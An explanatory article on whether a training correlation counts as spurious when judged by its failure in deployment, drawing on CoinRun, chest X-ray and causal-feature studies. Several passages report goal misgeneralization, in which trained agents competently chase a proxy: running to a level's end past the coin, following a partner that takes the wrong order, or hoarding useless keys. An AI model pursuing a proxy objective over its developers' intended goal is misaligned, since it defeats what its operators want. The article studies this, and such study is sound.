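# Deployment as the test of whether a training correlation is spurious

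## The claim and where it comes from

Machine learning systems find correlations in training data and apply them to new cases. Developers intend the systems to use some of these correlations but not others. For example, cows stand on grass and camels on sand in most photographs, so a program can tell the two animals apart quite well from the ground alone. Researchers call such unwanted correlations spurious. The word comes from statistics, where it describes a relationship that is not causal, meaning that two things vary together by coincidence or because a third thing drives both. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, trace how machine learning researchers moved away from that meaning, partly because their standard methods cannot distinguish causal correlations from others.

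Under one replacement, a correlation is spurious if it fails where the system is deployed, and a correlation that never fails there is not a concern.

### The coin game

The simplest case is CoinRun, a platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how well trained agents handle levels they have not seen before. An agent is a program that picks the character's moves, and training adjusts the program so that it earns more reward. The character starts at the far left of each level and a single coin lies at the far right, with obstacles in between that kill the character on contact. In the version that Langosco, Koch and colleagues used for training in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), reaching the coin earns 10 points and nothing else earns any.

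The target is what the developers want the system to detect, predict or pursue, which in this game is the coin. A proxy is another feature that correlates with the target in training, such as the right-hand end of the level. The coin is always at that end in training, so "get the coin" and "go right" earn the same 10 points on every level.

The training distribution is the set of situations the system learns from and how often each occurs. The deployment distribution is the set of situations it encounters in use and how often each occurs. Any difference between the two is a distribution shift, and many shifts leave the correlation in question intact. If the deployed game has new wall colours but the coin stays in the same place, the distribution has shifted and "go right" still works. If the designers scatter the coins, the correlation breaks. A correlation is broken if it held in training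 but is absent, weaker or reversed in deployment, by some stated measure.

A correlation is a property of the data, separate from how an agent uses it. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) notes that the literature uses "spurious" and "shortcut" almost as synonyms. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes them, saying that a shortcut appears only when a model bases its decisions on a spurious correlation. That wording assumes the correlation is bad. A more neutral definition is that a shortcut is a learned rule that relies on a proxy instead of the target. By this definition, "go right" is a shortcut whether or not the coins stay at the end.

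When the coins do move, a trained agent may keep running skilfully to the end of the level and miss them, as the agents trained by Langosco and colleagues mostly did. This is called goal misgeneralization. The agent remains competent but pursues the proxy in situations where the proxy and the target no longer coincide.

### Two claims in one criterion

The deployment criterion, stated in full, is that a training correlation is spurious if and only if it fails in the deployment distribution. People who use it usually want two things from it, and these deserve separate names:

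- The labelling claim: a broken correlation is spurious.
- The permission claim: relying on an unbroken correlation is fine.

The labelling claim is the "if" half of the criterion. The "only if" half implies only that an unbroken correlation is not spurious. The permission claim, that such a correlation is fine to rely on, also assumes that spuriousness is the only thing that can be wrong with relying on a proxy. Few people would grant that without argument, since a rule can predict well and still be unfair or unlawful.

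A person can reject either claim and still accept the other. *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a university textbook (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023), gives the hypothetical example of a model that learned before the Covid pandemic to predict loungewear sales by date. It might have done well until the lockdowns sent sales up. Someone could reasonably refuse to call the earlier seasonal pattern spurious, because the pattern was real and the world then changed. That person rejects the labelling claim but may still think relying on the pattern was fine while it lasted. Conversely, if ethnicity kept predicting loan defaults year after year, a critic could object to a bank using it at all and still agree that every broken correlation is spurious.

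Some authors use "spurious" in a way that leaves open whether a system may rely on the feature. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022), a study of image classifiers, calls a correlated feature spurious once the classifier treats it as a feature of the class. Such a feature need not be immediately harmful, because people use context too. It becomes harmful when it can trigger the class on its own, as when the classifier labels a picture of a bird feeder with no bird in it "hummingbird". *Spawrious* (2023) makes the same distinction.

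### Who holds what

The textbook comes closest to stating the criterion as a definition. Definition 2.27 describes a spurious correlation as a co-occurrence of cues, features or labels that "happens in the development stage but not in the deployment stage". Development covers training and all design choices, and deployment is when the finished model is used in the real world. The textbook's example is a training set of coloured shapes in which each colour always appears with the same shape, so a model can reach full accuracy by using either one. A model that learned colour then fails if users want it to recognise shapes in any colour.

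Under this definition, a cue is spurious if and only if it fails in deployment, so the textbook supports the labelling claim. It supports the permission claim only in a narrow sense, about accuracy. Mucsányi and colleagues write that when deployment matches training, any of the perfectly correlated cues is valid for performing well in deployment. Elsewhere, though, they hold that how a model solves a problem matters more than whether it does. They rule out disability, gender, ethnicity and religion as grounds for a credit decision, and they warn that an easy cue such as a parent's income may be unethical to use. They also describe spurious cues in their opening chapter as non-causal, which is a different test from Definition 2.27 and can give a different answer.

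Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, put the idea into probability theory. They divide a model's input into a core part and a spurious part and impose two conditions:

1. In the training distribution, the spurious part carries information about the target beyond what the core part already gives.
2. In the deployment distribution, it carries no such information.

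Formally, the spurious part and the target are conditionally independent given the core part in deployment, but not in training. This definition excludes the coin game, the best-known example of a treacherous proxy, if the coin's position is the core part. That position already determines where the reward is, so the right-hand end adds no information about the reward's location even in training, and condition 1 fails.

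Tanaka and colleagues also give stricter advice than the permission claim. They trained models to predict which of two search algorithms would do better on a problem. The algorithms look only at the order of the values they find, so stretching the values without changing their order doesn't affect how the algorithms behave. A model with access to the values themselves explained 85% of the variance on the original test problems, but 23% after the researchers stretched the values in this way. A model restricted to features that such stretching cannot affect explained 45% both times. Although the unrestricted model did clearly better on the original problems, they conclude that models should rely only on information the algorithms use.

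The most quoted definition comes from Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019). In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, they use an example about cows and camels to introduce the idea that a correlation is spurious when "we do not expect it to hold in the future" as it did in the past. They offer this as an intuition and write "when", not "if and only if". In their example, green pasture appears in 80% of the cow pictures in one set and 90% in a second set from another country. The link between cows and green is strong in both sets, but its strength varies, and they take this variation as a sign that a learner should discard the link.

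Arjovsky and colleagues recommend correlations that stay stable across environments and tie that stability to causes. They too stop short of permitting any correlation that happens not to break. They note that stability alone can be worthless, because a predictor that ignores all its inputs is perfectly stable but predicts poorly.

*A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022) makes a similarly limited claim. It says that reliance on a nuisance factor, such as the background of a photograph, "becomes problematic if" the factor's relation to the label varies between deployment environments. The permission claim requires "only if", because it holds that the reliance is acceptable when the relation does not vary.

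### Three versions of "fails"

The definitions also disagree about which deployment has to go wrong. Three versions are in circulation.

**Actual failure.** The correlation fails in the distribution the system actually encounters in deployment. Definition 2.27 and the two conditions of Tanaka and colleagues use this test. It is objective, but nobody can complete it before the system is in use.

In the expected-failure sense, a correlation is spurious if someone expects it to fail, based on the evidence available beforehand. This is the cows-and-camels definition. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) comes close to it by calling correlations spurious because they "tend to change" as real-world data shift, but its formal definition is instead that the feature is non-predictive of the label.

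Under the **possible failure** version, a correlation is spurious if it fails in at least one member of a deployment set, the deployment distributions that someone considers possible when the actual one is unknown. Arjovsky and colleagues switch to this version in their mathematics. They score a predictor by its worst error over all environments, observable and hypothetical, and give the example of an environment where someone has switched off the Sun. Almost anything may change between environments, but the average value of the target, given its direct causes, must stay the same, and the noise around that average must stay within a finite range.

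A small example of theirs brings out how demanding this is. A quantity X₁ causes the target Y, and Y in turn causes X₂:

- Y = X₁ + noise, where X₁ and the noise both have variance σ²
- X₂ = Y + noise of variance 1

The two training environments have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. The best linear prediction of Y from X₁ has a coefficient of 1 in both. The best linear prediction from X₂ has a coefficient of σ²/(σ² + ½), which is about 0.95 in the first environment and 0.98 in the second. By the same equations, X₂ accounts for at least 95% of the variance of Y in each environment, while X₁ accounts for only half. X₂ therefore predicts Y much better in any deployment that resembles the training data. But the set of environments also includes one where X₂ is fixed at one million regardless of Y, and a predictor that relies on X₂ makes very large errors there. Only the rule that uses X₁ alone keeps its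 error bounded across the whole set, so X₂ counts as spurious.

In the coin game, whether a correlation counts as spurious depends on which of the three versions is used. Suppose a developer trains an agent on levels with the coin at the right-hand end, and puts a 10% chance on a redesign that would scatter the coins. The redesign never comes. Under actual failure, the correlation was not spurious. Under expected failure, it was not spurious for this developer, but it was for a colleague who had the same data and saw the same outcome but had put the chance at 70%. Under possible failure, it was spurious all along, provided the redesign belonged in the deployment set. The permission claim also covers different correlations under each version. It covers the most under actual failure, and under possible failure it covers only those that hold throughout the deployment set.

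### How common the appeal to generalization is

Bell and Wang offer a rough count of how researchers justify the word "spurious". They searched Semantic Scholar for "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" and "shortcut", and kept the 713 papers that had at least one citation and a free PDF. From a random sample of 200, they removed irrelevant papers and weak preprints, which left 49, and then added 16 frequently cited works from the bibliographies. They each coded these 65 papers independently, then compared their readings and agreed on a shared codebook. With a research assistant, they screened the other 513 papers and applied the codebook to the 222 that remained, bringing the total to 287.

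| Ground for calling a correlation spurious | Papers | Share of 287 |
|---|---|---|
| It does not generalize to unseen data | 126 | 44% |
| It is not relevant to the task | 104 | 36% |
| It is socially or ethically harmful | 80 | 28% |
| A human would not use it for the task | 53 | 18% |
| It is not causal | 12 | 4% |

A paper could receive several codes, so the shares add up to more than 100%. For instance, Bell and Wang quote work by Nagarajan and colleagues for the claims that spurious features lose their value at test time and that they can produce unfair biases.

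Generalization is the most common ground, though short of a majority, and the older causal meaning has almost disappeared from this literature. The 44% figure is a poor estimate of how many researchers hold the deployment criterion. The category includes papers that use only a held-out test set, papers that build deliberately different test data, and papers that say only that a correlation does not hold "in general". Few of them specify a deployment distribution. The category's rule is also that models should use only correlations that generalize. A researcher can accept that rule and still forbid some correlations that generalize, so the survey doesn't measure support for the permission claim.

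## What it means for deployment to break a correlation

Whether deployment has broken a correlation depends on the measure, because two reasonable measures can disagree about the same system.

In the simplest case, a target Y and a proxy A are each either present (1) or absent (0). Chest X-rays give an example. *Mind the GAP* (2024), a paper on making models robust to changes in the mix of cases, mentions that their labels can correlate with the patient's age, the scanning position and even the font of the text on the image. Suppose Y = 1 means that a patient is ill, and A = 1 means that the patient lay down for the scan.

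Call the training distribution P and the deployment distribution Q. Three numbers describe P completely:

- P(Y = 1), the share of patients who are ill
- P(A = 1 given Y = 1), the share of ill patients who lay down
- P(A = 1 given Y = 0), the share of healthy patients who lay down

Everything else follows from these, including how often the proxy occurs, P(A = 1), and the chance that a patient who lay down is ill, P(Y = 1 given A = 1). Bayes' rule connects them:

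P(Y = 1 given A = 1) = P(A = 1 given Y = 1) × P(Y = 1) / P(A = 1)

Let m be a measure that is higher the more closely A goes with Y. The correlation is broken, by that measure, if m(Q) is lower than m(P) by more than a margin set in advance. The margin is needed because two samples of real data almost never agree exactly. If m is zero when A and Y are unrelated, the correlation is weaker in deployment when m(Q) is positive but smaller than m(P), absent when m(Q) is zero, and reversed when m(Q) is negative.

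### Four kinds of change

Suppose half the patients in training are ill, and A matches Y for 90% of the ill patients and 90% of the healthy ones. A system that relies on A completely follows the rule "predict Y = A". This is how the rule does in training and in four possible deployments:

| Distribution | Share with Y = 1 | Share with A = 1 | Accuracy of the rule | Positive predictions that are right |
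|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 50% | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| A is rarer, P(Y given A) unchanged | 26% | 20% | 90% | 90% |
| Y = 1 is rarer, P(A given Y) unchanged | 10% | 18% | 90% | 50% |
| A matches Y for 60% of each class | 50% | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| A matches Y for 20% of each class | 50% | 50% | 20% | 20% |

**How often A occurs.** In the first of these deployments, fewer patients lie down, but those who do are as likely to be ill as before. The rule's predictions are as reliable as they were in training, but its accuracy can still change if positive and negative predictions are not equally reliable. If 99% of positive predictions and 80% of negative ones are right, accuracy falls from 89.5% to 83.8% when the share of patients lying down falls from 50% to 20%. So a drop in accuracy doesn't by itself show that A has become a worse predictor of Y.

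**P(Y given A)** is how far a user can trust each prediction, so a fall in it always hurts people who act on the predictions. It can fall because of a change in the share of ill patients or in the proxy's distribution within each class. It can also rise, which makes the proxy more useful than it was in training.

**P(A given Y).** Suppose the hospital gets a new scanner and starts positioning patients with little regard for how ill they are. A then matches Y for only 60% of each class, and the rule does worse on both measures in the table.

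A reversal of sign is the most harmful, because the system would now do better to ignore the proxy. In the last row the rule is right 20% of the time, while a coin toss would be right 50% of the time. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a reversal of this kind. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know at the start, and in training it often had a partner that visited them in the correct order. The agent learned to follow the partner. When the researchers substituted a partner that always took a wrong order, the agent followed that one too and kept collecting negative reward, even though it could observe the reward. Standing still or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1.

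For two yes-or-no variables, the usual measures of association always have the same sign. If ill patients are more likely than healthy ones to lie down, then patients who lie down are more likely than the others to be ill, and vice versa. The measures can only differ on whether a correlation that keeps its sign has weakened.

### When the target becomes rarer

Moving the hospital's system can produce that disagreement. Suppose it moves from a ward where half the patients are ill to a screening clinic where 10% are, and ill and healthy people each lie down at the same rates as before. Out of 1,000 people at the clinic, 100 are ill and 90 of them lie down. Of the 900 healthy people, 90 also lie down. The system therefore labels 180 people ill and is right about half of them. It labels the other 820 healthy and is wrong about 10. In total it is right about 900 people, the same 90% as on the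 ward.

| Measure | Ward | Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of "predict Y = A" | 90% | 90% |
| Chance that a positive prediction is right | 90% | 50% |
| Chance that a negative prediction is right | 90% | 98.8% |
| Odds ratio between A and Y | 81 | 81 |
| Correlation coefficient | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Chance of illness given A = 1, divided by the overall chance | 1.8 | 5 |
| Accuracy gained over the best rule that ignores A | 40 points | 0 points |

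The odds ratio, which compares the odds of illness among those who lay down with the odds among those who did not, has not changed, so by that measure the correlation holds. By the correlation coefficient, it has weakened. But a positive sign now raises the chance of illness fivefold instead of less than twofold, so someone could fairly say that the correlation is stronger.

The unchanged accuracy is also weak reassurance, because a program that calls everybody at the clinic healthy is right 90% of the time. Judged by accuracy alone, the system gains nothing from using A.

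An agent can run into the same problem. Koch, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a maze with keys and chests for *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the first version of the goal misgeneralization paper that Langosco and colleagues published in 2022. Opening a chest earned a reward and used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key could open a chest. The test kept the same rules and changed only how common the two objects were. It had twice as many keys as chests, so only half the keys had any use. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest.

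### Which changes the published definitions count

Formal definitions of spurious correlation usually exclude changes in the share of each class. In *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer*, Yi, Wang and colleagues (2022) define a "correlation shift" as a change in how the attribute is distributed within each class. The share of each class and the way class and attribute together produce the input must both stay as they were in training. They treat a change in class shares as unrelated to spurious correlation, so under their definition the move from ward to clinic is not a correlation shift.

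Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, split a prediction into three factors. The first is the evidence for the label from the core features, the ones that define the class. The second is how much more likely the attribute is given the label than without it, and the third is how common the label is. They call a correlation spurious when the second factor is well above 1 in training but exactly 1 in the test data, which is close to the pair of conditions that Tanaka and colleagues use. They treat an uneven third factor as a different kind of shift, "class imbalance". *Mind the GAP* also distinguishes the two shifts. Its example of a class shift is a set of celebrity photographs in which 15% of the training pictures show blond hair but a larger share of the test pictures do.

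To work out why a system got worse and what to do about it, a researcher needs to know whether the proxy changed or the population did. But the difference matters little to the doctors at the clinic, whose system gives alarms that are wrong half the time. In real data, both problems often occur together. Yang and colleagues examined twelve datasets and classified four as having spurious correlations, and three of those four also had class imbalance.

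The definitions in *Mind the GAP* and by Yang and colleagues are also narrow in that they require the correlation to be absent from the test data. Read literally, they exclude a proxy that matches the target 90% of the time in training but only 60% in deployment, even though a system that relies on it would make four times as many errors in deployment.

The choice of measure also affects how developers build systems. Worst-group accuracy, a common measure in this field, is the accuracy on the group where the system does worst, with cases grouped by class and attribute. The rule "predict Y = A" scores 0% both on the ward and at the clinic, because it misclassifies every ill patient who stood up for the scan. Yang and colleagues trained over 10,000 models and found a trade-off between worst-group accuracy and worst-case precision, which is the share of predictions of a class that are correct,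 for the class where that share is lowest, so a developer who improves a model on one measure may make it worse on the other.

An agent that plays a game needs yet another measure, since it earns rewards instead of making predictions. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) say a level distinguishes the proxy from the target if some way of getting the best possible proxy score falls short of the best target score by more than an amount C. A level does not distinguish them if every way of getting the best proxy score also gets the best target score. In a shift, the share of distinguishing levels rises from a small α in training to a larger β in deployment.

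They prove that this is enough to allow a serious failure. They scale the rewards so that the total for a level lies between 0 and 1, and assume that training can stop at any agent within ε of the best possible average. If α is no larger than ε, one of the agents that training could produce pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and falls short of the best average there by more than β × C. For example, with α and ε both at 1%, β at 100% and C at 0.5, an agent could lose at most 1% of the available range in training but more than half in deployment. The theorem proves that such an agent exists, not that training will find it.

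### The CoinRun experiments

Koch and colleagues were the first to demonstrate, using CoinRun, that deployment can break a training correlation. They trained an agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 generated levels, with the coin always at the right-hand end. On new levels where the coin was placed randomly but within reach, the agent usually ran to the end without the coin, though it sometimes bumped into the coin by accident.

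The researchers counted failures of skill, in which the agent dies or gets stuck, separately from failures to pursue the target, in which it reaches the end without the coin. To find out how much variety in training would prevent the second kind, they trained more agents with the coin placed at random in 0%, 1%, 2%, 5% or 10% of the levels, and tested all of them with the coin always placed at random. Agents trained on a larger share of levels with randomly placed coins reached the end without the coin less often.

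Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite 2% as the share of distinguishing levels that prevents the failure in CoinRun, but in their own maze games, ordinary training needed about 10% in two cases and about 1% in a third. They also tried training methods that seek out the rare levels where the proxy and the target differ.

The published version of the CoinRun study examined what the agent had learned in more detail. During training, a part of the system called the critic estimates how much reward to expect from each situation. Across 950 images from different stages of the levels, its estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest when the agent was at the wall, but the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. So the critic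 had learned "reach the wall" and the part that chooses actions had learned "move right", two proxies that always coincide in the training levels.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* (2023). They trained an agent with the coin fixed at the end of the level, then tested it on 50,000 levels where the coin was in a random place. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of these levels and missed it in about 41%.

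A character running to the right will bump into many coins anyway, so that result is weak evidence that the agent had partly learned to find them. Armstrong and colleagues' baseline was a program that picked at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving right and down. It collected the coin in 55.50% of levels. The trained agent's advantage of 3.63 percentage points could plausibly come from avoiding monsters and lava, and when they watched it play, it went past coins without turning back. An agent trained with their company's own method did head for the coin, and collected it in 71.70% of levels. They warn that their scores differ considerably from those in the original study, which used a different baseline.

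By the definition above, moving the coins weakened the correlation but did not remove it. The agent still collects the coin more than half the time by running right, so a developer who counts only coins collected could miss that the agent isn't looking for them.

Shah and colleagues replicated the experiment with a different training algorithm. They averaged the results over ten training runs and measured the reward over 1,000 episodes. With the coin in the middle of the level, the agent trained on fixed coins typically ignored it and scored low. As a baseline, they ran the same agent with the coin invisible. The agent earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible, so it must have been running into the coin by chance.

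They also trained agents with the coin at varying distances from the end. Spreading coins evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough to produce an agent that went for coins anywhere in the level.

This 20% is the part of each level where the coin could lie, while the 2% in the earlier study is the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin, so the two are not comparable. Shah and colleagues placed coins in steps of 10% of the level's length, which suggests three possible positions, at 80%, 90% and 100%. If so, the coin was short of the end in about two thirds of the training levels. Their agent saw the proxy and the target separate much more often than an agent trained with 2% random coins did, but never by more than 20% of the level's length.

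In the videos that accompany *Goal Misgeneralization*, the agent trained on fixed coins runs to the end and stays there until the episode times out with no reward (*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* set the limit at 1,000 time steps in the original game). The agent trained on the rightmost 20% collects the coin and still dodges the monsters. The researchers label these videos as cherry-picked and also provide randomly selected ones.

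### One agent, two verdicts

Two companies could release the same agent, trained with the coin always at the right-hand end. One releases it in the original game, where the coins are still at that end and the agent collects them, so the correlation between the coin and the right-hand end is not spurious under the deployment criterion. The other releases it in a version with scattered coins, where the correlation is spurious. The agent and its training are identical in both cases.

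Whether a proxy is spurious in this sense depends on the target and the deployment. We can call the right-hand end of a CoinRun level a spurious feature only if we say which version of the game the agent will play. Similarly, the X-ray system's correlation can be spurious in one deployment and not in another, if the hospital measures the correlation by how often positive predictions are right.

Whether a correlation has broken also depends on what the developers wanted. In another experiment, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow gem in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow star and a red gem. Apart from occasionally getting stuck, it always went to the star. The training rewards were equally consistent with wanting gems and wanting yellow things. If the developers wanted gems, colour was a proxy and its correlation with the target has broken. But if they wanted yellow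 things, colour was the target and the agent did what they wanted.

Training data alone therefore cannot show whether a correlation is spurious in this sense. If A and Y are correlated in training, the deployment distribution could be identical to the training distribution, in which case the correlation holds and is not spurious. Deployment could also keep the same share of each class but reverse the correlation between A and Y, which would make it spurious. Every training example is consistent with both possibilities.

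Collecting more data of the same kind does not help. Yi and colleagues prove that the best possible model for the training distribution, with no sampling error, can be almost perfect on that distribution and still fail in a deployment where only the correlation has shifted. Shah and colleagues point out that two models can score equally well in training and behave differently afterwards. Which one a developer gets depends on the tendencies of the training method and on chance.

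Training data can also show how much worse a system would perform if the correlation broke. Yi and colleagues propose a measure of this, called conditional spurious variation. It is the largest difference in average error between any two values of the attribute within each class, averaged over the classes. The rule "predict Y = A" is always right about ill patients who lay down and always wrong about ill patients who did not, and the gap is just as large for healthy patients. Its score is therefore 1, the highest possible when each prediction is either right or wrong. A model whose errors don't depend on the attribute scores 0.

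They prove that when only the correlation shifts, a model's error in deployment differs from its measured training error by at most this score plus the usual sampling error. A hospital could calculate the score before deploying a model, provided it has recorded how each patient was positioned. It would then know how much the error could rise, though not whether it will. The calculation also needs some training cases of every combination of illness and position, including ill patients who stood up. In the original CoinRun levels, the coin is always at the right-hand end, so a developer with only those levels cannot calculate the score for that correlation.

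## The case for relying on a correlation that holds

Suppose the hospital knows that its next ward will position patients exactly as the last one did. The case for letting the X-ray system use their position is then about performance:

1. What matters about a predictor is how many errors it makes in use.
2. A correlation that holds in use causes no errors there beyond those the developers already saw in training.
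3. The best predictor without the proxy makes at least as many errors as the best predictor with it.

If all three are true, the hospital gains nothing by discarding the proxy and may lose accuracy.

A proxy that always matches the target causes no errors. If it matches 90% of the time, a system that relies on it alone gets 10% of patients wrong, but the developers knew that when they chose it. Premise 3 is true because a predictor can always ignore an input, but it concerns the best possible predictors, which training may not find. Opponents usually reject premise 1, because anyone who wants systems to use only causes, or only fair grounds, cares about more than errors.

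Bell and Wang point out that requiring a correlation to hold everywhere, not just where the system will be used, would make every correlation spurious, because every correlation fails in some possible distribution.

### Tides and moonlight

The phase of the moon affects both the tidal range (the difference between high and low water) and the brightness of the night. Neither causes the other. Floodlights along a harbour would brighten the night without changing the tides. The correlation is therefore spurious in the statistical sense, but Bell and Wang note that it probably reflects a stable natural pattern. They think a model that predicted tides from peak night-time brightness might do reasonably well.

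The relationship is nonlinear because the tidal range is largest around both the new moon and the full moon. A large range could therefore go with a very dark night or a very bright one, so predicting the tide from brightness works better than the reverse.

A harbour master with a light meter and no tide table would do better to use the meter's readings than to ignore them. By the deployment criterion, the correlation between moonlight and tides is not spurious in that harbour. It could be spurious in a city where street lamps outshine the moon.

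### How often the correlation can fail

The argument so far assumes that the correlation always holds. Suppose instead that it sometimes fails, in a made-up version of the coin game where a "go right" agent finishes 95% of levels and a "get the coin" agent finishes 90%, perhaps because going right is easier to learn. When the coin has moved, the "go right" agent picks it up by chance on 40% of the levels it finishes. The "get the coin" agent collects the coin on every level it finishes, and neither agent collects it on a level it fails to finish.

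Let p be the share of levels with a moved coin. The "go right" agent collects the coin on 95% of the other levels, and on 0.95 × 0.40 = 38% of the levels with a moved coin. Its overall success rate is

0.95 × (1 − p) + 0.38 × p = 0.95 − 0.57p

The other agent's success rate is 0.90 wherever the coin is. "Go right" therefore earns more as long as

0.95 − 0.57p > 0.90, or p < 0.05 / 0.57 ≈ 8.8%

If the "go right" agent finishes a share a of the levels, the other agent finishes a share b, and the "go right" agent picks up a moved coin on a share c of the levels it finishes, the break-even point is (a − b) / (a × (1 − c)). The break-even point is higher when moved coins are easier to hit by accident. Armstrong and colleagues' agent collected about 59% of randomly placed coins, and using 59% instead of the 38% above would raise the break-even point to about 14%.

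At p = 5%, the correlation is weaker than it was in training, so it counts as spurious under a strict reading of the deployment criterion. But the "go right" agent still succeeds on about 92% of levels and beats its rival. The argument from performance therefore supports a more permissive rule than the criterion, under which an agent should use a proxy whenever doing so gains more than it loses.

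The calculation also assumes that all failures are equally bad. Suppose instead that failing to finish has a penalty of 1 and finishing without the coin has a penalty of k. The average penalty per level is then 0.05 + 0.57kp for "go right" and 0.10 for "get the coin", and the two are equal when p = 0.05 / (0.57k). If k is 10, "go right" is the better choice only while fewer than about 0.9% of levels have a moved coin. A developer also needs an estimate of p to make this comparison.

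### What it costs to remove a proxy

Removing a proxy can reduce accuracy even when the proxy contains no information that the other features lack. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, show why with a very small example. Two core features, z₁ and z₂, determine both the target and the proxy:

- target: y = 2z₁ + 2z₂
- proxy: s = z₁ + αz₂, where α is some fixed number

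The only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 1 and y = 2. Many rules fit this example, and Khani and Liang assume that training produces the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. Without the proxy, that rule is 2z₁, which gives z₂ no weight. With the proxy, it is z₁ + s, because two weights of 1 have a smaller sum of squares than a single weight of 2. In terms of z₁ and z₂, this rule is 2z₁ + αz₂.

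The true weight on z₂ is 2. The rule with the proxy is closer to the truth than the rule without it if α is between 0 and 4, and exactly right if α is 2. If α is −2, it is twice as far off. Using the proxy therefore amounts to guessing about something the training data did not cover, and the guess can make the rule more or less accurate.

Khani and Liang then ran experiments on three real or semi-real datasets, repeating each experiment 50 times. The proxy was as common in the test data as in the training data.

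| Target | Proxy | Accuracy with proxy | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-hand digit in a pair of handwritten digits | Label of the right-hand digit, the same in 90% of pairs | 92.7% | 92.1% |
| Whether a celebrity in a photograph wears lipstick | Whether she or he wears earrings | 83.5% | 82.5% |
| Whether a Wikipedia comment is toxic | Identity terms in the comment, such as "gay" | 90.1% | 89.0% |

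The losses are small, about one percentage point or less. The labelled training sets were also small, with 1,000 examples for each image task and 500 for the comments. The gap on the digits shrank as Khani and Liang added training data.

They also recovered much of the lost accuracy by using the model with the proxy to label a large set of unlabelled examples, then training a model without the proxy on those examples and the original ones. The new model's accuracy was 92.7% on the digits, 83.2% on the photographs and 89.6% on the comments. In the image tasks, most of the loss came from a shortage of labels, so a developer with plenty of unlabelled data could remove the proxy and lose little accuracy. For the comments, they think part of the loss is unavoidable, because some comments are toxic only when they mention certain identities.

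### Causal features against all features

Many researchers expect models that use only the causes of an outcome to transfer better to new settings than models that use all the available features, because they think causal mechanisms stay the same when other things change. Nastl and Hardt (2024) ran a larger test of this in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, using 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, they trained models on one part of the data and tested them on both that part and a different one.

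They sorted the features by hand, with help from published research and a medical practitioner. For predicting diabetes, they counted four of the 25 features as causal: education, former smoking, sex and marital status. They also defined a wider "arguably causal" set, with 17 features in total, which included features such as obesity and diet that may be both causes and effects of diabetes. They classed six more features as effects, including high blood pressure and heart disease.

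Among about 42,000 trained models, those with all the features had the best accuracy, within the margin of error, in all 16 tasks, both on familiar data and in the new setting. Their accuracy also dropped significantly less than that of the causal models in 7 tasks. The causal models had a smaller drop in only one task, predicting deaths in hospital, because they predicted the more common outcome for every patient.

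In five of the tasks, some features were effects of the target. Adding these to the causal features improved accuracy in the new setting in all five, although models that used only the effects did extremely badly there in two. This fits the argument from performance well, since a symptom can be very useful for detecting a disease it does not cause.

The comparison is partly between models with few features and models with many. In two of the hospital tasks, Nastl and Hardt counted 5 of 7,491 features as causal, and in 7 of the 16 tasks the causal models did little more than predict the more common outcome. Such models are a weak test of whether causal relationships transfer. But models using the wider set of features also did not outperform models using all the features in any task. Neither did training methods designed to find causal relationships, which Nastl and Hardt could try on eight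 tasks.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, argue that the models with all features did better because the non-causal correlations happened to hold. In the three tasks with the largest gaps, which concerned income, public health insurance and voting, many non-causal features had almost the same relationship to the target in the new setting as in the old one. Several features that Nastl and Hardt had called causal, such as place of birth and race in the income task, had shifted a lot. Machlanski and colleagues suspect that these features were misclassified or that unmeasured causes were involved.

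They also ran a simulation in which a causal feature x and a group of non-causal features r predict the target:

y = ax + s × (b·r) + noise of variance 1

Here b·r is a weighted sum of the non-causal features, and s sets the strength and direction of its link to the target. In training s was 1, and the model with all the features did better when s was also 1 in the test data. The model with x alone did better when s was −1, which reverses the correlation.

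The same equation gives a break-even point between those two cases. Suppose that x and r are unrelated, that b·r has mean zero and variance V, and that there is enough data to learn the training relationship exactly. The average squared errors are then:

- with all features: 1 + (1 − s)²V
- with x alone: 1 + s²V

These are equal at s = ½, so the non-causal link can lose up to half its strength before the developer would do better to drop it. Nastl and Hardt likewise found in simulations that only a strong shift gave causal features the advantage, and they stress that their results do not contradict the theory. The theory concerns the worst case, as in Arjovsky and colleagues' example with X₂ fixed at one million. The features in the 16 tasks changed far less than that.

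### Adapting to a changed correlation

Besides using a proxy as it is or discarding it, a developer can sometimes measure how the correlation has changed and adjust for it. Eastwood, Singh and colleagues argue in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* that features with an unstable link to the target often carry extra information that would help if the system used it correctly in the new setting.

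In *Beyond Invariance*, Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022) developed a method for doing this without labelled cases from the new setting. They assume that only the mix of target and proxy changes. In the X-ray example, an ill patient who lies down must produce the same kind of image at both hospitals, but the share of such patients can differ.

The developers train a model to estimate the probability of each combination of illness and position from an image. They then multiply each probability by that combination's share of patients in deployment, divide by its share in training, and rescale the results to add up to 1.

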